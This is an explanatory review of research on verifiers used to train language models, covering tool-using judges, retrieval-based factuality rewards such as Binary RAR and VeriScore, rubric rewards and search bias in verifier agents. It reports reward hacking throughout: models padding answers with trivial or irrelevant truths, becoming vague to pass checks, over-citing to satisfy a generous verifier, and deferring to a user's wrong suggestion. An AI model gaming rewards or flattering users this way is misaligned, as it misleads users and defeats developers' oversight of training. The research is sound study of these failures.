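You et al. conclude that judges with tools have "no uniform agentic advantage". The clearest advantage was TIR-Judge's on RM-Bench, where the wrong answers contain subtle errors and the writing style varies. TIR-Judge beat the best judge without tools by almost ten points, while the other four agentic judges scored below all three judges without tools. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognize objectively correct answers, TIR-Judge was about level with the judges without tools. Its position there is uncertain because You et al. give its score as 66.7, while its developers report 72.0 in their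 own results table.

The judges in this comparison differ in their underlying models and training as well as in their tools, so the TIR-Judge experiments are better evidence on the tools themselves. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) first gave Qwen3-8B a Python interpreter without further training. Its average accuracy over five kinds of task went from 65.5% to 65.7% when it compared two answers, and fell from 61.1% to 56.7% when it scored answers one at a time. After reinforcement learning with the interpreter, the same model reached 75.7% on the comparisons. As a control, Xu and colleagues repeated the training on the same data with code execution switched off. The judge with code was consistently better on reasoning and on following precise instructions, and slightly worse on chat and safety.

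Counting is a simple case in which code helps. One instruction asked for a letter entirely in capitals with at least 40 O's. The trained judge wrote a short program that counted 58 in the first answer and 60 in the second. It correctly chose the first because the second contained lowercase letters. Without tools, Qwen3-8B counted 23 and 20, then chose the second answer because it supposedly contained more.

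However, the interpreter cannot account for all of TIR-Judge's lead on RM-Bench. TIR-Judge beat the best judge without tools by 8 points in mathematics, but by 11 points in chat. During training, it received full reward on general chat questions only if it did not call a tool. Its lead in chat therefore more likely comes from the training data or the training method.

### The right calculation of the wrong quantity

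Suppose a car drives to a town at 60 km/h and returns by the same road at 40 km/h, and a question asks for its average speed. The generator averages the two speeds and answers 50 km/h. A verifier that makes the same mistake enters (60 + 40) / 2 into a calculator, gets 50 and accepts the answer.

The correct answer is 48 km/h, because the car spends more time at the lower speed. If the town is 120 km away, the trip out takes two hours and the trip back three, so the car covers 240 km in five hours. The distance makes no difference, since for any distance *d*

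average speed = 2d / (d/60 + d/40) = 48 km/h.

The calculator worked correctly, and it would have caught a generator that averaged the speeds and then wrote 52. But it doesn't check the decision to average the speeds, and here it makes the wrong verdict look better supported. If the generator sometimes gives the correct answer, 48, the verifier will reject it, and training will push the generator toward the wrong answer.

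A calculator can therefore reduce the number of errors a verifier accepts while raising the proportion it shares with the model being checked. Suppose that, of 100 answers, 10 contain an arithmetic slip and 10 use the wrong formula. Without a calculator, the verifier misses 4 of the slips and 6 of the wrong formulas. With one, it catches every slip but still accepts the same 6 wrong formulas. False acceptances fall from 10 to 6, and the remaining 6 all come from misconceptions that both models share.

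A reference answer of 48 would solve the problem, so CoSineVerifier, which uses reference answers, is less exposed to it than a judge that has to work out the answer itself. The verifier could also calculate differently, for instance by simulating the trip hour by hour, but that only works if it doesn't start by assuming that averaging is correct.

Language models make enough arithmetic mistakes to make a calculator worthwhile. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, asked GPT-5.2 to multiply whole numbers without tools or written work. It got every product right up to 126 × 126, but gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, separately tested models' ability to set up the right expression for a word problem and to calculate its value. When the models had to answer immediately,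 calculation was by far the bigger obstacle. Letting them reason step by step mainly improved the calculation and did little for the set-up. The tests used simple word problems and fairly small models, with at most 32 billion parameters. In number puzzles, *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) found that planning mistakes became much more common when a puzzle had four numbers instead of three.

Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, tested seven models on 1,000 competition problems, with and without a code interpreter. The interpreter raised the average share of correct final answers from 37.8% to 43.3%. Among solutions with correct final answers, errors shifted from arithmetic toward faulty logic, unjustified assumptions and unsuitable methods. With the interpreter, models often tried many numbers and treated the pattern as proof. The shift is probably smaller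 on ordinary questions, because the researchers picked problems for which code is useful but not sufficient. GPT-5, one of the seven models, also classified the errors and may have missed some.

These experiments concern models that solve problems, but a verifier that uses code can make the same mistake. It may accept a false general claim after testing it on a few numbers and finding no counterexample.

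Medical calculations show the remaining errors in more detail, because each one requires choosing a formula, finding the right values in a patient's notes and doing the arithmetic. In an example from *MedCalc-Bench* (2024), a collection of such tasks, GPT-4 chose the right formula and values for a patient's LDL cholesterol, but calculated 215 − 10 − 385/5 as 142 instead of 128. Checking the arithmetic with a calculator would have revealed the mistake.

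*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) describes a system that uses generated programs to do the arithmetic. In its best run, 80 errors came from values the model extracted incorrectly, and 66 came from the programs or from conventions such as rounding and units. In one case, the model missed that a patient who takes atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, has high cholesterol. In another, the program picked the wrong drug because it searched for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". The programs calculated exactly, but they used the wrong inputs or the wrong rule.

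Formulas can also go out of date. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) points out that a model has to recall which version of a medical formula applies, such as the 2009 or the 2021 version of a widely used equation for kidney function. If the generator and verifier both recall the older version, the verifier will accept the outdated result even if it uses a calculator. Looking up the current formula before calculating would correct the error, but only if something prompts the verifier to look it up.

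## Rewarding answers that web pages do not contradict

A calculation can settle a question about average speed, but most factual writing has no single correct answer. A biography may contain thirty claims, and many different biographies of the same person would be acceptable. To train a model on such writing, a developer needs a reward that works without an answer key. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2026) presents one called Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, or Binary RAR. The reward is 1 if a set of web pages contradicts nothing in the answer, and 0 otherwise. Retrieval means finding relevant documents and giving them to a language model to read.

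### One verdict for the whole answer

The researchers took prompts from people's conversations with a chatbot and used a language model to select those that call for checkable facts. They ran Google searches based on a reference answer to each prompt, saved up to ten pages, and dropped any prompt with fewer than three reliable pages. They did this before training, so computing the reward requires no live search.

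During training, the generator writes eight answers to each prompt. For each answer, BM25, a formula that ranks text by matching words and gives rare words more weight, selects eight passages from the saved pages. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, reads the prompt, the answer and these passages, and looks for contradictions such as a wrong date or name. Under its instructions, it should ignore omissions and pass any claim that the passages neither confirm nor contradict. For short factual questions, the generator earns the reward if it answers correctly or responds that it does not know.

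If that were all, the generator could earn full reward by answering every prompt with one safe sentence. Training therefore includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. It maximizes

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved from their original values, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The ideal solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

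(starting probability) × e^(reward/β).

Training raises the probability of every answer with a reward of 1 by the same factor, so if one was twice as likely as another before training, it stays twice as likely afterward. The researchers use this property to argue that their reward suppresses answers with errors without changing the model's other habits. A reward with many possible values favors some acceptable answers over others, so it can change a model's style along with its accuracy.

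### Fewer claims, and far fewer false ones

The researchers compared Binary RAR with two other rewards. VeriScore, originally an evaluation method, splits an answer into atomic claims, checks each against search results, and reports the share that the results support. This makes it a continuous reward, with values from 0 to 1. The other reward was a language model's rating of the answer's overall quality. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The hallucination rate is the percentage of claims without support in the evidence for long answers, and the percentage of wrong answers for short ones. AlpacaEval measures how often a language-model judge prefers the model's answers to a fixed set of others.

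| Reward | Hallucination rate, long answers | Hallucination rate, short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| General judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

The general judge's poor result is weak evidence about the value of retrieval, because the researchers also gave that judge a different task. It gave more weight to elaborate detail than to accuracy. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the answer's score by only 0.1. A fair test of retrieval would give Qwen3-32B the same instructions to look for errors but no passages, and none of the paper's alternative rewards does this.

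On long answers, Binary RAR beat VeriScore by only three points. The VeriScore run was also half as long, because the researchers stopped it after 1,000 steps to limit the damage to the model's general usefulness. The two methods differed more clearly in how much of this damage they did. VeriScore training lowered the model's AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points, while Binary RAR lowered it by less than one.

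The model learned to leave unsupported claims out of biographies. The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so unsupported claims fell from about 21 to 5. Similarly, on PopQA, a set of short questions about well-known and obscure subjects, the trained model declined to answer 55% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22% to 40%. When the researchers made it answer every question, it was about as accurate as before training (20.6% compared with 20.2%).

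Training thus added almost no knowledge. It taught the model to leave out claims it was likely to get wrong, which works only if the model's uncertainty is some guide to its errors. On a new topic, the model has only that uncertainty to rely on, because no search corrects it. The remaining errors probably include many that the model makes confidently, and a related model judging from memory would likely share some of those.

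### How an answer can pass without being useful

An all-or-nothing reward strongly favors answers with fewer claims. Suppose every claim independently has a 90% chance of passing. An answer with three claims then passes 73% of the time, one with ten claims passes 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of the time, and one with thirty claims passes 4% of the time. If the generator writes eight thirty-claim answers to a prompt, there is a 71% chance that all of them fail, and a method that compares answers within a group then gets no training signal.

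This incentive remains even if training preserves the relative frequencies of error-free answers. Suppose the starting model writes ten-claim and three-claim answers equally often. Since three-claim answers pass about twice as often, they make up 68% of the answers that pass. A model that only stops giving failing answers will therefore write three-claim answers 68% of the time instead of half the time.

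The researchers saw an extreme version of this when they weakened the drift penalty. With β = 0.001, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers that contained few errors because they said little. Raising β to 0.003 restored the detail. The researchers write in their lay summary that models "can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers", but this experiment shows that the reward alone does not prevent it.

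Models trained on VeriScore exploited it differently, by writing broad, trivially true statements and adding correct information that had little to do with the question. For example, an answer scores 0.70 if the evidence supports seven of its ten claims, and adding ten obvious truths raises the score to 0.85. The same padding gains nothing under Binary RAR, because the original ten claims still have to pass.

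Binary RAR does, however, reward removing a doubtful claim much more than VeriScore does. If an answer makes nine claims that each have a 90% chance of passing the check and a tenth that has only a 50% chance, dropping the tenth raises the expected VeriScore from 0.86 to 0.90 but doubles the chance of passing Binary RAR, from 19% to 39%. This fits the selective pruning in the biographies. Replacing a precise date with "in the early twentieth century" also makes a claim more likely to pass, so Binary RAR relies on the drift penalty to keep the model specific.

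The researchers tested three variants to find out which features of the reward mattered. One gave a full reward whenever at least half of the claims had support, but it was still sensitive to writing style. Another rewarded the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict, and the model responded with correct but less relevant statements. The third kept Binary RAR's verifier but had it rate responses from 0 to 10, and the model learned to write in the style that the verifier tended to rate highly. Such preferences have less effect on the reward when the verifier only decides whether the evidence contradicts the response.

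### Claims that the pages do not mention

Passing every claim that no page contradicts avoids rejecting many true claims, since a search can easily miss the page that would confirm one. But it also lets some false claims through. For example, if an answer invents a minor award and the saved pages never mention the person's awards, the verifier accepts the claim.

Such gaps are probably common. Eight passages of up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words) hold at most roughly 3,000 English words, and these have to cover every claim in the answer. The pages also come from searches built around a reference answer, so they are most likely to cover the facts in that answer. If a generator takes another approach to the question, the pages may not cover its claims. Even where they do, they may be wrong or out of date, or the verifier may misread them.

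In principle, training could favor claims about obscure details, because the passages rarely address them. Suppose the model gets such details wrong half the time, but the passages address them only one time in ten. These claims would fail the check 5% of the time. Well-documented facts that the model gets wrong 10% of the time would fail twice as often if the passages always addressed them, although they are far more likely to be true. The generator never sees the saved pages, but it could still learn that obscure details are rarely penalized.

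The evaluation provides some evidence that the model did not invent obscure details on a large scale. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the evidence does not support it, so such inventions would have raised the measured rate. In that respect the evaluation resembles VeriScore more than Binary RAR, which makes Binary RAR's lead more convincing. But both rewards and the evaluation depend on a language model that compares claims with retrieved text, so a falsehood that appears on many web pages can pass all three. The verifier and the generator also both come from the Qwen3 family, so a mistake they share is likely to pass unless one of the passages contradicts it.

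### Adding detail and relevance to the reward

Meta researchers using VeriScore as a reward found that it could reward correct but irrelevant facts. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one of their early models answered that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law, which scored highly for accuracy and detail.

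Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, therefore propose a reward with three parts:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W.

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that search results support. The first part measures accuracy, and the second rewards detail. W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and relevance count. Adding 1 to T avoids division by zero and penalizes very short answers. A single supported claim scores 0.5 for accuracy, while ten score 0.91.

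They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different combinations of these parts and averaged the results over six collections of prompts. In the final column, a score of 50% means that a GPT-4o judge rated the trained model's answers as good as the original model's.

| Parts of the reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against original model |
|---|---|---|---|
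| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The two runs trained without a relevance check had the largest shares of supported claims but the lowest win rates. Chen and colleagues examined answers from the run that rewarded accuracy and detail, and found that general, less pertinent statements had inflated both the share and the number of supported claims. Adding the relevance check brought the win rate back above 50%, with accuracy less than two points lower than when accuracy alone was rewarded.

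The effect of the detail term is less certain. At λ = 0.01, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims increases the reward by only about 0.002, so ordinary variation between training runs may explain part of the difference between those two rows. The main model omits the term (λ = 0), so the headline results, a fall of 23.1 percentage points in the hallucination rate and 23% more supported claims, come from a reward with two parts.

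The relevance check uses no outside tools. The original Llama model writes its own answer to the prompt, compares it with the new one, and picks the better one. Search results help keep the generator accurate, but the only check on its relevance comes from a closely related model, which may favor the same kinds of answers. The final comparison uses GPT-4o, a model from another company, which makes it less likely that the gain depends on Llama's own preferences.

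Chen and colleagues also used different models to check claims in training and in the final evaluation, but both versions of the checker searched Google. No humans checked the results because, the researchers say, this would have cost an estimated $4 per answer. They acknowledge that training may have fitted their model to quirks of VeriScore.

### Mixed results in a rerun

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained several models with the VeriScore reward and with Binary RAR as baselines for their own method. They evaluated long answers with a score that combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, so a model cannot score well just by saying little.

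| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Llama improved by more than six points with either reward, but the two smaller Qwen models hardly changed. These scores are not hallucination rates, so they do not contradict the earlier results directly. Still, removing unsupported claims while keeping the correct ones should raise the combined score considerably. For an answer with S supported claims out of T, the score is

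2S / (T + K),

provided that S is no larger than K, the number of correct claims expected of a complete answer. If K were 20, the biography counts from the original Binary RAR experiment would give a score of 35 before training and 51 after it. On biographies, Luo and colleagues measured 39.9 for Qwen3-8B before training and 40.1 after.

The selective pruning therefore seems not to have recurred, at least not to the same extent. This may be because Luo and colleagues used GPT-5 as the evaluator, or because prompts or settings differed. Researchers also have less reason to tune a baseline carefully than to tune their own method. The rerun does not support the idea that an all-or-nothing reward is generally better than a continuous one, since the two scored within a point of each other on every model.

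Their own method uses the search-based check to prepare training examples instead of to compute rewards. It labels each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, rewrites the answer to rely on the reliable steps, and trains the model to imitate the rewritten answer. This raised Qwen3-8B to 69.1 and Llama-3.1-8B to 71.8. Because the examples are fixed in advance, the model cannot keep adjusting its answers to fit the check's mistakes, although it can still learn any mistakes in the examples.

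### Which verifier errors training exploits

In factual writing, nobody knows the true reward for every answer, so it is hard to tell how much a flawed verifier has misled the generator. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with an artificial task. A model explains why an access-control policy allowed or blocked an action, and cites some of ten features of the case, such as the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so a program can work out exactly which features determined each decision. An explanation loses marks if it leaves out a deciding feature or cites one that made no difference.

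The researchers trained a small model against several faulty verifiers for 150 steps each, while the exact program recorded the true score. The model's true score was 0.731 before training. Where a row lists two values, each comes from a separate training run.

| Verifier used in training | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Accepts any features sufficient for the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
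| Ignores unnecessary features | 0.692 |
| Checks only whether the decision is right | 0.714 |
| Misreads 5% of the features at random | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of the features at random | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Uses an outdated copy of the policy | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model reads the explanation | 0.865 |

The verifier that checked only whether the cited features were sufficient could always be satisfied by citing almost everything, and the model learned to do this. In the first run, the verifier's own score reached 0.940 while the true score fell. The verifier that ignored unnecessary features encouraged the same padding. When only the decision was checked, the model soon got full marks every time and had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps.

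The outdated policy did little harm. It often gave the wrong score, but it usually still ranked the better of two explanations higher, and the training method depends mainly on that ranking. Arunkumar and colleagues call the probability of preferring the worse explanation the selection error. In their experiments, it helped predict the damage before training, which Egashira and colleagues had found the overall error rate could not do.

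Random errors also did damage. At a rate of 15% per feature, they did about as much as the exploited verifiers, but they corrupted the scoring of roughly four in five explanations. For the same amount of misranking that reached the training process, verifiers that were too generous did 2.3 times as much damage as those that were too strict, so the researchers recommend erring on the strict side.

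The size of the effect is unclear. In ten further runs with different software and settings, the sufficiency verifier always did some damage, and in seven the damage exceeded two standard errors. But the damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

This advice does not clearly favor VeriScore over Binary RAR. VeriScore is stricter about claims without evidence, which Binary RAR passes, but it gives full credit for obvious or irrelevant truths, much as the sufficiency verifier gave full credit for unnecessary features. A model can add such padding to almost any answer. It is harder for a model to find falsehoods that pages it has never seen happen not to address, though longer training may make such falsehoods easier to find. The important question seems to be whether the generator can easily produce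 the answers that the verifier overrates.

### What a stronger verifier improves

A more capable verifier might avoid some of these problems. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with rubrics, which list the requirements for an answer to a particular question. A verifier without tools decides which requirements an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of requirements it credits. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then judged the same answers against the same rubrics.

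They took the requirements that the verifier had newly credited since the previous checkpoint and counted how many of these credits all three reference judges rejected.

| | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak verifier, start to end of training | 39% to 65% | 63% to 75% |
| Strong verifier, range during training | 15% to 21% | 19% to 28% |

Before training, the weak verifier wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical requirements, as judged by the panel's majority. By the end, most of the newly credited requirements were false acceptances. Training had rewarded answers that the verifier wrongly credited, which made these mistakes more common. The strong verifier's share of wrong credits was lower and did not grow.

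The stronger verifier gave about one-seventh as many wrong credits, but they were of the same kinds and in nearly identical proportions. Both verifiers passed answers that met only part of a requirement, treated something implied as stated, or accepted a passage because it was on the right topic. A stronger verifier is therefore not necessarily more independent. The three reference judges may make some of the same errors, in which case the true number of wrong credits is higher.

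Even a verifier that applies a rubric correctly cannot account for what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the reference judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

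Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the content of the rubrics is responsible. About 90% of the rubric weight rewards an answer for including something, and less than 9% depends on whether statements are correct or on avoiding undesirable content. The generator learned to include more, and the number of incorrect claims rose. Binary RAR has the opposite bias. It penalizes errors and gives no credit for information, so answers become too short unless the drift penalty is strong enough. A better verifier would reduce wrong verdicts under either reward, but the rubrics would still give little weight to correctness, and Binary RAR would still give no credit for information.

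### Looking up citations

References are easier to check than general factual claims. Language models often invent papers with plausible titles and authors, and human readers do not reliably notice. A program can look up each reference in a scholarly database and reward the generator if it finds a matching record, without relying on a language model to judge whether the paper sounds familiar. Even if the generator and a verifier have both learned to associate a well-known researcher with a paper that does not exist, the lookup will find no matching record.

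Finding a record confirms only that the paper exists. Suppose an answer states that a drug prevents strokes and cites a real trial that found no such effect. The title, authors and year all match, so the false sentence earns the reward. A generator can also learn to cite famous papers on the general subject, because they are the safest to name. To check whether a paper supports the sentence, the verifier has to get the paper's text and interpret it, which brings back the retrieval and reading errors that the lookup avoided.

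## How a starting belief changes what a verifier searches for

Binary RAR's verifier read pages that the researchers had saved before training. A verifier that runs its own searches instead decides what to look up, which results to open and when to stop. It usually starts from the claim it is checking, and a query built from a false claim may return mostly pages that repeat the claim.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured how much a starting belief matters. They asked ten models questions about invented people and events, so the models could not answer from memory, and recorded every query, opened document and final answer.

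### Invented worlds with known answers

A program wrote 1,000 small "worlds", each with 19 to 29 documents, typically 17 or 18 words long. It labeled each document by its role, for example by which answer it supported. The models could run a keyword search, which returned up to three titles with short snippets, or open a document in full. The same query always returned the same results, so the researchers could change one starting condition and compare what the model did next.

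In one experiment, the researchers changed only the order of the search results. A typical question was who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents named Ines Ashdown, the correct answer, and two named Maren Morrow. The first page of results always held one document for each name and one irrelevant document, and the researchers swapped the positions of the two relevant documents. Each model could make three tool calls.

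Nine of the ten models adopted the wrong answer more often when the wrong document came first. The increase ranged from 7.6 percentage points (GLM-5) to 66 (MiniMax M2.5). The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, returned too many empty responses for a comparison. In a version without search, where the models received all five relevant documents in full, the order had no detectable effect on nine models and an effect of 7.5 points on Qwen3-Next.

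However, the two versions differ in more than whether the model searches. With three calls, a model can search once and open both documents, which gives it one source for each name. The full set has three sources for the correct name and two for the wrong one. Some models also avoided the wrong answer by declining to choose, as GLM-5 did in about two thirds of cases even when it had all the documents. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that the two versions were not equally difficult. The experiment shows that order can decide the answer when the evidence is closely balanced, but not that searching itself makes a model easier to sway.

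Models also went wrong in different ways. When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 opened the document supporting the correct answer in only 58 of 200 worlds. It never adopted the wrong answer in those 58 worlds, but it did in 43% of the other 142. MiniMax opened the correct document in 181 worlds and still adopted the wrong answer in 66% of them.

### What a suggested answer does

In the other experiment, each world had three documents for each of two candidates. Firsthand records from the time supported the correct candidate and later records named the wrong one, so a careful reader had some reason to choose correctly. The models could make up to eight tool calls. In the neutral version, the user asked who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. In the version with a suggestion, the user also said, wrongly, that it was probably Maren Corvane and asked the model to check.

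The table shows the six models that lost accuracy. Counter-evidence means documents that support the correct answer. In each pair of figures, the first is for the neutral version and the second is for the version with the wrong suggestion.

| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Search returned counter-evidence | Model opened it | Wrong answer after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76% → 21% | 76% → 21% | 19% → 12% |
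| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 76% → 35% | 76% → 33% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 76% → 66% | 58% → 26% | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 76% → 75% | 75% → 68% | 23% → 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 76% → 75% | 76% → 74% | 1% → 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75% → 75% | 75% → 74% | 5% → 18% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss, and the researchers excluded Fable 5 because of its missing responses.

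After the suggestion, the two GPT models mostly stopped finding counter-evidence. The suggested name appeared in 79% of Luna's queries, up from 14% before. Because the search matched keywords, these queries mainly returned documents naming Corvane. Luna may have been looking for confirmation, or it may have used the name because the user had mentioned it. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Sol never gave the wrong answer in the 66 worlds where it opened counter-evidence, so nearly all of its drop in accuracy came from not reading those documents.

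Qwen3-Next's search results usually included counter-evidence, but the model didn't open it. GLM-5 and Haiku opened counter-evidence about as often as before but gave the wrong answer more often. A better search engine would have done little to help these models.

### A claim is already a suggested answer

A verifier checking the claim "Maren Corvane wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables" is in much the same position as a model whose user suggests Corvane. The task contains the wrong name, so the obvious search query does too. The generator that wrote the claim therefore also influences which evidence the verifier finds.

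Overall accuracy figures can hide this. Correct suggestions raised the models' accuracy by 2.0 to 30.5 points, with the largest gain for Luna. Suppose that 80 of 100 claims are true and that Luna's gains and losses carry over to checking them. Starting from the claim instead of a neutral question would then produce about 24 more correct verdicts on the true claims and about 9 fewer on the false ones. Overall accuracy would rise by about 15 points even though the verifier would accept more false claims.

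One possible remedy is to ask who wrote the tables, find an answer, and only then compare it with the claim. *From Verdict to Process* (2026) describes a similar verifier, trained to write questions about a claim, search for an answer to each, and then give a verdict. The wording of the questions still matters, because a question like "Did Maren Corvane write the tables?" puts the name back into the query.

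Xiao and Yu's results may not carry over fully to real verification. Their documents were only a sentence or two long, while a real page about a disputed author would often mention both names. Some of the loss may also come from deference to the user, which should matter less when a verifier grades another model's output. Deference seems to explain GLM-5's results better than Luna's, because GLM-5 read the counter-evidence and still sided with the user, whereas Luna's queries changed.

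The researchers also asked the models to state a hypothesis before searching. This changed accuracy by between −6.0 and +9.5 points, and the only detectable effect was an improvement for GLM-5. This is weak reassurance, because the models had no prior knowledge of the invented world they were tested on and little basis for a firm guess. But a verifier that has learned the same false fact as the generator starts with a false belief that matches the claim it is checking.

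### Instructions to look for counter-evidence

Xiao and Yu tried two instructions on six of the models, again with the wrong suggestion in place. One was to search for evidence against the model's leading hypothesis before answering. The other was to open at least one source for each candidate the model had seen.

| Model | Accuracy change, "search for evidence against" | Accuracy change, "read both sides" |
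|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| GLM-5 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |

The instruction to search for opposing evidence recovered almost all of Sol's loss and about two thirds of Luna's. The instruction to read both sides helped these two models less, perhaps because it applies only to candidates the model has already seen, and a search for Corvane may return no one else.

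GLM-5 gained 30 points although it opened counter-evidence only 1.5 points more often, so the instruction probably changed how it weighed documents it was already reading. MiniMax opened counter-evidence 7 points more often but became less accurate. A developer who measured only whether the verifier consulted both sides would have counted MiniMax's change as an improvement. The researchers describe these tests as exploratory and do not explain MiniMax's decline.

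*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar habit in a task where no user suggests anything. A model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, guesses the rule, and proposes further triples to learn whether they fit. If the model guesses "increasing even numbers" and the rule is "increasing numbers", testing 3, 5, 9 would reveal the mistake, but testing 8, 10, 12 would not, because it fits both rules. Qwen3-32B, reasoning step by step, proposed only about one triple that contradicted its current guess for every seven that fitted it. Models that proposed contradicting triples more often also found the rule more often.

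The six models that reason before answering had an average success rate of 42%. Prompts borrowed from psychology, such as one asking for a triple opposite to the last in some respect, raised it to 56%. Among models that don't reason first, one of the two prompts often lowered the success rate, from 33% to 10% for Qwen3-32B.

### A slanted search that hardly moved the verdicts

An earlier experiment seems to point the other way. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, studied HerO, a fact-checking system that first has a language model write imaginary fact-checking articles about the claim. It uses these passages as search queries, on the assumption that real articles will resemble them. It then turns the sentences it finds into questions and answers, which a model uses to reach a verdict.

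For each of 500 real claims, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B write passages that supported the claim, opposed it or gave both sides, then ran the rest of the system separately on each version. For any two versions, the number of documents in both sets of results divided by the number in either was between 0.42 and 0.56. Bakke and Heggelund describe about half of the documents as unique to each slant, but if the sets were equally large, changing the slant replaced 28% to 41% of each set.

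The verdicts changed little. Supportive passages raised the share of claims labeled "supported" by 4 percentage points and lowered the share labeled "refuted" by the same amount. The other versions changed no label's share by more than 0.8 percentage points.

These are changes in the totals, so verdicts that switch in opposite directions cancel out. In an example from the appendix, the system correctly labelled a claim "refuted" with opposing or balanced passages, but judged the evidence conflicting with supportive passages and insufficient with the original prompt. The system's benchmark score, which also depends on the evidence, fell from 0.518 to 0.48 with supportive passages and 0.49 with opposing ones. Llama refused to write at least one supportive passage for 94 of the 500 claims, compared with 2 for opposing passages. The supportive slant was therefore weakest on claims that Llama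 treated as sensitive, such as one that 5G causes COVID-19.

Even so, an effect of 4 points is much smaller than Luna's 43.5, and several differences in design could explain the gap. The most important is probably that every version of HerO, including the baseline, started from the claim. Xiao and Yu compared a suggestion with a neutral question, while Bakke and Heggelund compared different slants on a topic the claim had already set. An article that denies that Sean Connery turned down an Apple commercial contains almost the same keywords as one that confirms it.

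The slanted passages were also used only to find documents, so the model that gave the verdict never read an argument for either side or was told that a user believed the claim. HerO also searched a large store of sentences from fact-checking sites, where one page may both state the claim and refute it. In Xiao and Yu's worlds, by contrast, each relevant document supported only one candidate, so a query that found documents for only one candidate returned no evidence for the other.

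Together, the two experiments suggest that a slanted query is most harmful when evidence is scarce and divided between opposing sources. This may be true of many obscure claims, and a generator can produce any number of those.

### Agents that search for what they already suspect

A model can also supply the starting belief from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested this with BrowseComp, a set of questions designed to require long web searches. Without any tools, six models answered 20% to 45% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts.

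The researchers then gave the models a search tool but removed every document that supported the correct answer. Average success fell from 26.1% without tools to 6.2%, and MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The models apparently knew many of the answers but dropped them when the search did not confirm them. In a separate analysis of ordinary searches, more than half of all queries were based on information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a document.

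The researchers conclude that agents mainly use search to confirm their guesses. Their evidence is suggestive, but a query based on a guess can also be a good way to test that guess. The reduced collection also contained documents chosen to look relevant without supporting the answer, and these could have misled a model that was searching sensibly. Still, the drop shows how a verifier could reject a true claim it would have accepted from memory, only because the search found nothing.

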